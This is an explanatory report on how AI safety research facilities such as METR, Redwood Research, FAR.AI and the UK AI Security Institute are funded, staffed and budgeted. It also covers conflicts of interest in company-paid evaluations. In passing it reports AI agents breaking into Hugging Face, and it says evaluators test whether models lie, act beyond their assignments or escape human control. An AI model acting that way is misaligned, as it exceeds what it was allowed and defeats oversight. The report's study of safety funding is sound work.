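# Funding and public-private partnerships for AI safety research facilities

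## What an AI safety research facility is and where its money comes from

An AI safety research facility is an organisation with its own staff and budget whose main work is studying, testing or reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It mainly needs researchers, computing power and access to AI models. The most capable models belong to a few frontier AI companies, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments and philanthropists pay for much of the research. The companies increasingly contribute too, in cash or in kind, so researchers may come to depend on the firms whose products they study.

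AI safety research facilities study a wide range of risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, studies, among other things, how much a model can help someone carry out a cyber attack, how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or escape human control. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, concentrates on loss of control and tries to establish whether developers are heading towards it.

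### Research and evaluation

Some of this work is open-ended research. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend. Control researchers look for ways to oversee and contain systems that might not. A good answer in either field is useful to every developer.

Evaluation means examining a particular company's model or safety procedures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual method, in which researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Depending on the result, the developer may add safeguards, disclose a problem or postpone the release.

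The source of funding matters more for evaluations than for alignment research, because a bad evaluation can delay a release, which is expensive. A company that funds alignment research may steer researchers towards its favourite topics, but it has little at stake in any single finding. Third-party evaluators, meaning those outside the developer, are valuable because they might report unwelcome results. But when a company pays for a test of a model it hopes to sell next month, it has a lot at stake in the result, and an evaluator who wants more work knows which result the company would prefer.

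The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022), which covers all outside funding, makes a similar distinction. If a funder wants the university to test or evaluate the funder's own proprietary materials, including software, the university can never treat the money as a gift, even if the funder calls it one. It must treat the money as a sponsored award, an exchange in which the funder gets something back. The policy leaves conflicts of interest to other rules, so it doesn't address whether such funding biases the results.

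Many facilities do both research and evaluation. UK AISI tests leading models before release and also conducts and funds alignment research. METR publishes research on how to measure what AI agents can do, then uses those methods to assess named companies. When a company funds such an organisation, it matters what the money is for, but even a gift for general research could make the evaluators reluctant to criticise the donor.

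### Who runs them

A government institute is a state body, overseen by a minister, that researches and tests advanced AI. UK AISI, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such an institute can bring national-security officials and AI researchers together to work side by side, as TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported of UK AISI.

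An independent non-profit, such as METR, belongs to no government, university or company. It picks its own projects and has to raise its own money, mostly from donors.

A university centre is a research group that is legally and financially part of a university. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, does research and trains students. Led by faculty director Stuart Russell, it is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and relies on "gifts from independent donors" (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). Such a centre must follow the university's rules on outside money, and a professor usually can't sign alone for a company's contribution.

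An arm's-length public body is one that a government creates and at least partly funds but does not run from day to day. The nearest current example is the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will operate as an independent non-profit with £100m from the British government and up to £200m in company commitments. It is a borderline case of AI safety because its mission is to use AI against biological threats in general, only some of which come from AI. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees it as part of a British strategy of setting up AI institutions outside existing departments.

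### What each payer can demand

Funders use the words gift, grant and contract loosely. The University of California tells its staff to ignore the label and read the terms, because companies sometimes send a "gift" with deliverables attached and private foundations call almost everything a grant. UC Irvine's *Gift vs. Grant vs. Contract*, a guide from one of the university's campuses, sorts the usual terms roughly like this:

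| | Gift | Grant | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the work | The recipient, within any general purpose the funder names | The lead researcher | The funder |
| What the funder receives | Thanks, a short narrative, a basic financial report | Technical and financial reports, sometimes deliverables | Deliverables, reports and milestones, sometimes as a condition of payment |
| Funder's part in the work | None | None | Monitoring and feedback |
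| Can the funder take the money back? | Hardly ever | Yes, if the recipient departs from the agreed plan | Yes, if the recipient departs from the agreed plan |
| Terms on intellectual property | None | Possible | Usual, and often extensive |

AI safety facilities draw on five sources of money, and these fit the table only approximately.

Public appropriation is money that a parliament or ministry sets aside in its budget. On paper, a government can demand more than any other funder, because it sets the institute's remit, can ask for an account of the spending, and can change both the remit and the sum the next year. But governments do not always want the toughest scrutiny of AI companies. TIME pointed out that Britain had reason not to antagonise them, since its leaders hoped for growth from an industry that the companies could expand or withdraw. Universities and non-profits also receive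 public money, with conditions attached. The University of California, for example, treats all support from the US federal government as a sponsored award.

A philanthropic grant comes from a foundation or a wealthy individual. Some grants pay for one project, and the funder can expect reports on it. Others are unrestricted, so the recipient can spend the money on any part of its mission. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists both kinds on its donor page, *Funders*. In 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $2.74m for a public tracker of data centres and $22.7m for general support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records just under $12m for CHAI over five years, on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. With five years of funding, a director can start a project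 that may fail or displease the funder in the second year.

Philanthropy is attractive because a foundation usually has no model of its own to protect. In 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two groups of outside analysts. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), so a donor's money supported the scrutiny of OpenAI.

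Philanthropic money has its own weaknesses. One is concentration. Of the roughly $50m in donations for which Epoch AI gives a figure, about $48m came from Coefficient Giving. Donors' fortunes may also rise and fall with the AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, said it had not independently verified that projection. Anthropic listed in November 2026. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit then leading a public statement against Anthropic, called the company's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of donations, or with METR's list, which includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane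 Street. Chen (2026) makes a weaker, more plausible claim in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, which suspects that even the big donors outside the companies have much of their wealth tied to AI.

A corporate gift is a donation from a company, which in principle receives only thanks and a short account of how the money helped. At UC Irvine, even a condition that researchers must release their results as open source turns the gift into a sponsored award, because the funder is then directing what happens to the results. No rule can stop a recipient from hoping for another gift. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

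Fee for service is payment for a defined piece of work. The customer sets the scope and can make payment depend on delivery, and the two sides negotiate who may publish what. Epoch AI lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, as well as work with OpenAI on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models. It aims to charge at least what an industry consultant would, to avoid subsidising its clients, and before taking a job it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but an outsider can't work out how much comes from companies, because the page that lists the commissioned work gives amounts for nearly every donation and none for that work. Public bodies can also be customers. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical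 help to the European AI Office.

An in-kind contribution is support other than money, such as computing, staff time, access to a model, or model credits, which are prepaid use of a company's AI models. *Gifts versus Grants*, from the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR), counts in-kind support for research as a gift, with no duty to report back. A facility can still depend heavily on such support, and a company that can stop supplying credits has influence without demanding anything in return. METR, for example, takes no company cash but uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

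### Partnerships, donations, purchases and access

"Public-private partnership" has a narrow meaning in infrastructure. The World Bank's *What is a PPP* defines it as a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, bears significant risk and is paid according to performance. Most such contracts run for 20 to 30 years, and a typical one is for a toll road. This definition is of little use here because AI safety research does not work this way.

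Research policy has a looser definition of a public-private partnership. Moreddu (2015), in *Public-Private Partnerships for Agricultural Innovation*, sets out the version that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted for science and technology in 2004. It covers formal arrangements in which public and private actors both take part in decisions and invest scarce resources, such as money, staff, facilities or information, in pursuit of a specific goal. The partners carry out and finance the work jointly, which distinguishes a partnership from contract research or the purchase of a service. MITRE's *Defining PPPs* places more emphasis on control, with the partners deciding goals, structure, governance and roles together.

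In a partnership, each side contributes something and has a say. A donor contributes something and then gives up control. A buyer specifies what it wants and pays for it. In an access agreement, a company lets outsiders use its model on stated terms, but there is no joint programme to steer. The British government negotiated an access agreement in 2023. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. The two sides settled on tests that ran on the companies' own servers, and TIME reported that the companies promised to keep no logs of them.

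An invented company, Larkfield AI, could support an invented university laboratory that studies how to catch models lying. If Larkfield sends the laboratory £2m for research on honesty in AI and asks only for a letter at the end of the year, it has made a donation. If it pays £2m for a report by March on whether its next model lies, it has made a purchase. If it lets the laboratory try the model for six weeks before launch and no money changes hands, the two have an access agreement. Larkfield and a public research council have a partnership if the council puts in £3m and a building, Larkfield puts in £2m of model credits and lends two engineers, and a board with members from both chooses the projects each year.

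The joint programme needs the closest scrutiny because it gives Larkfield a vote it never had as a donor. If the board considers an evaluation of Larkfield's next model, Larkfield can vote on whether and how anyone examines its own product. The partners could keep evaluations out of the joint programme, or have Larkfield's board members leave the room when the board discusses them. Combining a gift with other agreements also needs care. Larkfield might make its donation and, in the same week, sign a separate, free agreement to share its private data with the laboratory. UC Irvine reads such side agreements together with the gift, and may decide that the whole arrangement is really a grant or a contract.

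Governments use the word "partnership" more loosely than the OECD does. Both the government and the companies are contributing to the AI Biosecurity Lab. When it launched in October 2026, it was unclear whether the companies would also share in the decisions, and the Cabinet Office had not yet given details of a scientific advisory committee that will draw partly on industry.

### Why companies are involved at all

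Even a government that paid for all the research itself would struggle to keep AI companies at a distance, because they hold most of what the research needs. They have the models, and the British officials who asked for the weights in 2023 concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. They also have much of the computing. Facilities can get some elsewhere. UK AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5bn, and Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for a computing budget, but neither arrangement provides access to unreleased models. The companies also employ, or used to employ, many of the trained people. UK AISI's chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety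 consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies at some point. The companies, in turn, want independent evaluation from the facilities. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. One estimate in NPR's report puts the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at only a few dozen.

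## The budget and staff of a small non-profit laboratory

A small AI safety laboratory spends most of its money on staff and most of the rest on the computers and models they use. Most American non-profits have to file a public annual tax return, Form 990. Redwood Research had only six employees in 2024, so the large sums on its return for that year are easy to trace.

### Where the money goes

According to Siviq, a website that republishes these returns, Redwood spent $2.92m in 2024. About $680,000 of that was a grant and building improvements that it transferred to a new charity, Constellation. Redwood had been running Constellation itself, as a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Redwood's own work cost about $2.24m.

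Redwood spent $842,000 on its six employees, including payroll taxes and benefits, and another $337,000 on contractors. Together, these made up a little over half the budget.

Computing came next. Form 990 has no separate line for it, but a non-profit must name its highest-paid contractors. Redwood named DigitalOcean ($298,000) and Lambda ($175,000), which rent out computing power, and OpenAI ($150,000), which sold it access to models. These payments total $623,000, or 28% of the cost of Redwood's own work. Some of that may also be included in the $337,000 for contractors, in which case Redwood spent a smaller share on people than it appears.

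These laboratories also need engineers to write the software that gives an AI agent a task, runs it many times and records what happened. METR built its own platform for this, called Hawk, and released it for others to use. METR said in its June 2026 progress report that it had moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs.

Evaluators may also have to pay people to do the same tasks as the models. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Most of the tasks in its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less. By METR's progress report of November 2025, the best models could complete many of these, so METR was building longer ones. At an assumed $100 an hour, one person's attempt at an eight-hour task costs $800, and at an 80-hour task, $8,000. Testing therefore gets more expensive as models improve,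 even if the laboratory's staff does not grow.

Operations staff handle recruitment, payroll, offices and grant reports. In November 2026 METR listed seven operations staff and 25 technical staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team. FAR.AI, another Berkeley non-profit, does technical safety research and runs workshops. In 2024 it classed $1.09m of its $8.6m spending, about 13%, as management and general costs, according to Siviq. Both FAR.AI and Redwood reported spending nothing on fundraising that year, although staff must have spent time writing grant applications.

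Redwood reported spending only $7,932 on premises in its return. But it also paid $121,000 in "membership dues", which may have been rent for desks, since Redwood had just handed over a shared workspace.

Security matters more to an evaluator than to most charities of its size, because it may hold confidential information about unreleased models. METR (2026) described two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model, but it worked only for public models. Attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR investigated with outside security consultants and believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. A laboratory should therefore budget for routine protection and keep a reserve for investigating incidents.

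Redwood spent $2,884 on lawyers, $36,000 on accountants and $2,200 on insurance in 2024. A laboratory that negotiates confidentiality and access terms with several AI companies should expect a much larger legal bill.

Reserves are money the laboratory hasn't spent yet. METR ended 2024 with $5.4m in net assets, about eight months of spending at that year's rate. Redwood ended it with $6.5m, enough to continue its own work for nearly three years. It needed those reserves because its income fell sharply that year. *Redwood Research Group Inc*, an entry in the news organisation ProPublica's database of tax returns, records income of $13.9m in 2021, $12m in 2022, $10m in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024.

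### Why pay dominates

An AI safety laboratory has little to pay for besides staff. It needs no telescopes or clean rooms, and it can rent its most expensive equipment by the hour. Salaries made up $4.1m of METR's $8.2m spending in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The salary figure excludes payroll taxes, benefits and contractors.

Each person is also expensive, because the people who can do this work could earn a great deal at an AI company. According to its 2024 return, Redwood commissioned an outside study to help set its chief executive's pay. For other officers, it looked at what machine-learning engineers earned in the San Francisco Bay Area, published salaries from organisations such as OpenAI, and job offers its own staff had received from other employers.

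Redwood paid its chief scientist $315,000 in 2024 and its chief executive $272,000. In 2022 its best-paid employee was a member of technical staff who earned $385,000, well above any of its executives. The market for technical skill seems to set the top of Redwood's pay scale, whereas in most charities the chief executive earns the most. METR paid a little less, and its pay varied less between employees. Ten of the eleven employees named in its 2024 return received between about $216,000 and $268,000, including what some of them earned from a related organisation.

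METR recruits people who might otherwise join a frontier company, and has said that fundraising limits how many it can hire. It doesn't rely on cheaper, less experienced people because companies' arguments for the safety of their models depend more and more on details of the training, and an evaluator who doesn't understand the training can't judge those arguments. For some projects, though, a laboratory could sensibly hire less experienced people.

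A charity that matches an AI company's salaries still can't offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary if the company is growing fast. It has to rely on people who prefer the work, such as the economist Tom Cunningham, who joined METR in 2025 after working at OpenAI. Small laboratories also compete with each other for staff. Redwood's chief scientist in 2024, one of its six employees, was on METR's technical staff by November 2026.

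### Three laboratories compared

The table keeps annual income apart from later commitments, which are promises of money that may arrive over several years.

| | Income | Spending | Headcount | Spending per head | Later commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6m (2024) | $8.2m (2024) | About 20 (2024, estimate) | About $400,000 (2024, estimate) | About $71m (six months to August 2026) |
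| FAR.AI | — | $8.6m (2024) | 15 researchers (before expansion announced in January 2026) | — | Over $30m (2025) |
| Redwood Research | $22,060 (2024) | $2.2m (2024, without the Constellation transfer) | 6 employees (2024) | About $374,000 (2024) | $36m grant (reported in 2026) |

METR's 2024 headcount is a guess based on its wage bill. If average pay was $200,000, salaries of $4.1m would cover about 20 people. A lower average would mean more people and less spending on each. Redwood's spending per head overstates what an extra employee costs, because contractors did some of the work. Dividing FAR.AI's spending by its 15 researchers would be wrong because the figures come from different years, the 15 exclude other staff, and FAR.AI's overseas activities in 2024 included $1.46m in grants to recipients in Europe.

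METR received $13,603,035 in contributions in 2024, almost all of its income. In November 2025 it said that each of its three main programmes could make excellent use of about $5m in 2026, or $15m altogether. Within a year it had raised $71m, nearly five times that total, according to an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. Donors may pay this over several years, so it is not a reliable measure of METR's new annual budget.

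FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but did not say when it would receive or spend the money. It planned to expand its research team from 15 to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year and run three workshops a year instead of two.

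Even a tax return can mislead here, because American accounting rules generally count an unconditional pledge as income in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives later. A laboratory can therefore report one year of very high income followed by years of low income while its bank balance changes fairly smoothly. The timing of pledges does not explain Redwood's $22,060, however. Redwood had only $76,000 in unpaid pledges and grants at the start of 2024, so it was living on its savings.

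### A budget for twelve people

Suppose a laboratory in Berkeley employs a director, six researchers, three engineers, an operations manager and someone to handle communications and grant reports. It tests models and publishes research, buys all its computing at full price, and has no income from AI companies. The amounts below are assumptions, set close to the METR and Redwood figures where those exist.

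| Budget line | Assumption | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research salaries | Six at $230,000 | $1,380,000 | 30% |
| Engineering salaries | Three at $210,000 | $630,000 | 14% |
| Director and two support staff | $240,000, $140,000 and $130,000 | $510,000 | 11% |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 15% of salaries | $378,000 | 8% |
| Contractors | Building tasks and doing them for comparison | $250,000 | 5% |
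| Computing and model use | $100,000 for each of nine researchers and engineers | $900,000 | 20% |
| Premises | Twelve desks at $1,000 a month | $144,000 | 3% |
| Security | Consultants, monitoring and equipment | $120,000 | 3% |
| Legal, accounting and insurance | $50,000, $45,000 and $15,000 | $110,000 | 2% |
| Travel, recruitment, software and other costs | | $178,000 | 4% |
| Total | | $4,600,000 | 100% |

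That is about $383,000 per person. Employees account for 63% of the budget, or 68% with contractors included. If companies pushed up salaries by a fifth and the laboratory matched them, its costs would rise by $580,000 a year. That is more than it spends on premises, security, lawyers, accountants and insurance combined, so a director couldn't cover the increase by moving to a cheaper office.

Assume also that the laboratory raises exactly what it spends, $4.6m a year, and holds $2.3m in reserve. If every donor stopped giving, the reserve would last six months, a period known as the laboratory's runway. If some income continues, the runway is longer. Its length in months is the reserve divided by the gap between monthly spending and monthly income.

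| What happens | Income per year | Spending per year | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income stops | $0 | $4.6m | 6 months |
| All income stops and computing needs double | $0 | $5.5m | 5 months |
| A grant covering half of income ends | $2.3m | $4.6m | 12 months |
| Computing needs double | $4.6m | $5.5m | About 31 months |
| The grant ends and computing needs double | $2.3m | $5.5m | Between 8 and 9 months |

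Losing the grant is much worse for the laboratory than a doubling of its computing costs. It can reduce those costs by running fewer experiments or using cheaper models, though this would limit the research somewhat. Staffing is harder to cut in small steps. Donated computing, like the free tokens METR receives, would also ease pressure on the budget for as long as the donating company kept providing it.

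The director has twelve months to close a gap of $2.3m. A researcher costs about $376,000 a year, including taxes, benefits, computing and office space, so closing the gap by cutting staff would mean losing about six of the laboratory's nine researchers and engineers. The director would rather look for a new grant. But if the search takes nine months and fails, only $575,000 will remain, about six weeks of spending at the old rate, and the people with the best outside offers may already have left.

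The calculation also assumes that the laboratory may spend the whole reserve on anything. If $1m of it belongs to a project that hasn't started, only $1.3m is available for existing salaries and rent. If the laboratory then loses the grant that provides half its income, that money will last a little under seven months.

### How philanthropic grants work

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2025 it gave the field roughly $400m in 226 grants, an average of nearly $1.8m each. It accepts applications but usually finds grantees through its own research, so a laboratory it hasn't noticed may have trouble getting a grant.

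The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35m in 89 grants in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10m to AI safety in 27 grants. It concentrates on academic research. These totals are estimates from public announcements, but they are good enough to show how much the funders' giving differs.

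The average SFF grant was about $390,000 and the average Schmidt grant about $370,000. If the hypothetical laboratory lost its $2.3m grant from Coefficient Giving, it would need about six average SFF grants to replace the money. Only Coefficient Giving routinely makes grants of that size, so a laboratory can approach many other funders without finding one that could take over its main grant.

The timing of grants makes budgeting harder. SFF closed its 2026 application rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, so an applicant could wait several months for an answer. Budgets often rely on grants that last a year or less. Epoch AI received its larger general support grants from Coefficient Giving in June 2022, April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026. The 2024 grant was $4.1m, 40% less than the year before, and the 2026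 grant was more than five times as large as the 2024 one. With a five-year grant like the one Good Ventures made to CHAI, a director doesn't have to wait each year to learn whether the money will be renewed.

Restricted money pays only for what the donor and the laboratory have agreed. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a typical example in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). It gave FAR.AI $500,000 for tests of whether models manipulate people, which FAR.AI was developing for a group working with the European Union's AI Office. Such a grant suits a donor who cares about one result. It may cover a share of the rent, but it won't pay a good researcher who is between funded projects.

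Unrestricted money can fill a laboratory's reserve or pay for a test that nobody had thought of when the year began. Small donations are often the most flexible. METR's *Why donate?* directs most small donors to a giving website, which combines their gifts and passes them on without restrictions.

Small donations are also tiring to collect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, set out to raise $6m at the end of 2025. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that about 350 people had given $1.8m, almost a third of it on 31 December. SFF matched $1.6m. MIRI was still well short and expected to spend much of 2026 asking for more, until a single donor offered $2.9m in January, more than the 350 had given together.

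Relying on one large donor has advantages. The laboratory writes one main application, and a donor who knows the work well may accept a project that a newcomer wouldn't understand. Epoch AI has grown largely on Coefficient Giving's money. But a change in the funder's strategy, or one grant officer's doubts, can halve the laboratory's budget through no fault of its own. Having more donors doesn't necessarily remove this risk, which also depends on how much each one gives. FAR.AI named five principal supporters and argued that diversified funding would help it withstand changes, but it did not say how much of the $30m each gave. Five equal supporters would protect it well, but if one of them gave $25m, the other four could do little to replace it.

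### Apart Research in 2025

Apart Research is a non-profit that runs short research competitions and then helps the most promising participants become AI safety researchers. It had published at major conferences, attracted many funders, and won well-regarded grants in 2024, but in 2025 it ran so short of money that it launched an urgent public appeal.

By its own account, Apart had counted on another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that supports individuals and new projects, because it had exceeded the goals of its last one. The evaluator ranked Apart's application second among those they handled, but the fund turned it down because the request was large and the fund was short of money. A few hundred thousand dollars would have been a large share of the roughly $3m it gave away that year. Coefficient Giving had also given Apart less than it hoped, and funders replied late.

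Apart had a range of funders, but most of them did not pay for its main work of finding and training researchers. It could get restricted grants for particular research projects fairly easily. For its main work, it depended mostly on Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. When one of these three refused and another gave little, the project grants could not cover the shortfall.

Apart also blamed its own planning. Its funding grew from 2022 to 2024, and it expanded as though the growth would continue, though it said its budget had risen by no more than half in a year. It thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It also said it had paid too little attention to whether its funders had money and spent too little time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts in person.

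The funders may have thought that Apart's training was a poor use of scarce money, in which case the funding system worked as intended. Apart replied that good projects are often rejected and that grantmakers had not reviewed its applications thoroughly enough. Its evidence is strongest for the Long-Term Future Fund, where it ranked highly but the money had run out, which suggests that the fund was short of money rather than unconvinced. The modest support from Coefficient Giving is harder to interpret, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a grantmaker was overworked or unimpressed. A laboratory needs a reserve that can cover a shortfall from either cause.

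Apart survived. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave it $200,000 to fund a six-month team to measure how AI models manipulate people, again for the European AI Office. The work is useful, but the grant is short and restricted, the kind Apart could already get.

Funding across the field has improved since then, as the commitments to METR and the latest grant to Epoch AI suggest. The new money has gone disproportionately to established organisations with measurable technical work, so a young laboratory that trains people should still plan for a funding shortfall like Apart's in 2025.

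### Selling services or becoming a company

A laboratory that wants to depend less on donors can sell its expertise and remain a charity. Epoch AI does this on a large scale. Its clients have included AI companies, the investment firm Bridgewater, an electricity research institute, the British government and METR, which commissioned help with a benchmark. It reinvests any profit, mainly to subsidise its public research.

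FAR.AI also takes paid work but caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total annual revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. Like Epoch AI, it aims to charge these developers market rates. Governments and non-profits can get discounts and are exempt from the cap.

Such a cap protects a laboratory from dependence on AI companies, but it also means that company work can't replace the income lost when a large donor leaves. Suppose the invented laboratory adopted FAR.AI's rule and lost its $2.3m grant. With $2.3m of other income, it could sell AI companies at most about $256,000 of services before they made up 10% of the new total, which would fill a ninth of the gap. The laboratory could sell even less if donations fell further, when it would most need the income.

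Sales also use staff time. At $383,000 per person per year, a $256,000 contract priced at cost would occupy one person for about eight months, taking them away from the research the remaining donors were paying for. Services help the general budget only if clients pay well above cost or want something the laboratory was going to do anyway. Public clients may fit better. METR's small contract with the European AI Office, for example, is for help with assessing loss-of-control risks, which METR already studies.

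Becoming a company would let a small non-profit laboratory sell shares to investors and give shares to its staff, which would help with the hiring problem that a charity can't solve. It could also grow without waiting for a foundation's next round of grants. But donors to a company can't normally claim a tax deduction, and many foundations give only or mainly to charities, so the laboratory would lose much of the income that METR, FAR.AI and Redwood depend on. If an existing American charity became a company, the new owners would also have to pay a fair price for its assets.

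The larger difficulty for an evaluator is finding customers to replace its donors. The few companies that build frontier AI models are obvious customers for tests of those models, but investors would want sales to grow, which would give managers a reason to please those companies. An evaluator that mainly served governments, banks or insurers would have less of this problem, if they bought enough evaluations to keep it in business. For work that is valuable mainly because it may embarrass an AI company, a charity with a year's reserve and more than one large donor looks safer, even though it will lose some good staff to employers that can offer shares.

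## Government institutes and their budgets, pay and exposure to politics

A government institute gets its money from a ministry's budget, so it doesn't have to win grants or find customers. But it depends on ministers and legislators, who can also change what it works on. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test advanced AI. Three years later, the British institute's annual budget was roughly six to eight times that of the American one, which had no permanent director.

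### How the money reaches an institute

In Britain, the Treasury periodically agrees a budget with each department for several years ahead, and Parliament approves the money each year. Each department divides its budget among its programmes. UK AISI is a programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the minister in charge can raise or cut its funding, and the Chancellor can add money in a Budget. Knowing its income a few years ahead helps an institute recruit and start long projects, although a new government can revise the agreed budgets.

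In the United States, Congress usually appropriates money for one fiscal year at a time, starting on 1 October. It can also set detailed conditions on how an agency spends that money. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, would give the International Trade Administration, another part of Commerce, $590m. The agency could spend at most $65,000 on any one car and $294,300 on official entertaining, and would have to spend at least $16.4m on enforcing trade rules against China. It could carry over only $102m into the following year. Congress could set similar conditions for CAISI, such as a minimum amount for testing models before release.

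The money often arrives late. Congressional negotiators published their bill for fiscal 2026 in January 2026, more than three months after that fiscal year began. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 was still awaiting committee debate on 12 November 2026. Until a spending bill becomes law, agencies normally operate under a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending, which makes it hard to hire people or start anything new.

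The president can propose cuts, but Congress doesn't have to accept them. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that the Trump administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by 57%. The negotiators' bill cut it by about 3%. So Congress has most of the power to cut a US institute's budget, while the administration runs the institute from day to day. A British government with a majority in Parliament can both cut an institute's budget and run it.

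### UK AISI's budget

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up UK AISI as a task force in 2023 and made it a permanent institute that November. TIME reported that he modelled the task force on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. The institute has close ties to the rest of the government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, was previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

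The institute started with £100m. By May 2026 the government had backed it with £360m, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120m on 24 October 2026. The Chancellor, John Healey, included this in his Budget a few days later, bringing the total to £480m.

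These totals cover several years, so they show little about the institute's annual spending. Two comparisons with CAISI give a better idea. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10m a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies about $80m, or £60m. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at $15m, including a loan, and the British institute's at almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90m, or about £67m.

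At £60m to £67m a year, £360m would last between five and six years. The institute was less than three years old in May 2026, so the £360m probably includes money for later years. The New York Times compared this total, about $480m, with the $10m that CAISI would receive in 2026. The total is 48 times CAISI's figure, but the British institute's annual budget is only about eight or nine times as large.

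The extra £120m would raise the annual budget by £40m, or about two-thirds, if spread over three years, and would roughly triple it if spent in a single year.

Extra public money for AI safety can also go to bodies other than UK AISI. The same Budget provided £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) noted. UK AISI already tests for loss of control, so the government will have to decide how to divide the work between them.

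### UK AISI's staff and pay

UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. Dividing £60m by 100 gives £600,000 (about $800,000) per employee, twice what the hypothetical twelve-person laboratory in Berkeley spends per employee.

Staff costs account for less than a third of the institute's annual budget. Apart from senior leaders, employees earn at most £145,000. Even if everyone earned that much, and pensions and payroll taxes added another third, the total would be about £19m. The rest of the budget presumably goes mostly on computing, contractors and outside research, including the Alignment Project, a research fund to which companies also contribute. If ministers cut the budget, university researchers might therefore be affected before the institute's own staff.

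The institute has advertised jobs paying £145,000 (about $195,000), which is a lot for a British civil servant who isn't a senior manager. It reaches such sums by adding a large technical allowance to an ordinary civil-service salary, which lets it compete for engineers without raising pay across the department. But nearly all the employees named in METR's 2024 tax return earned more than $195,000.

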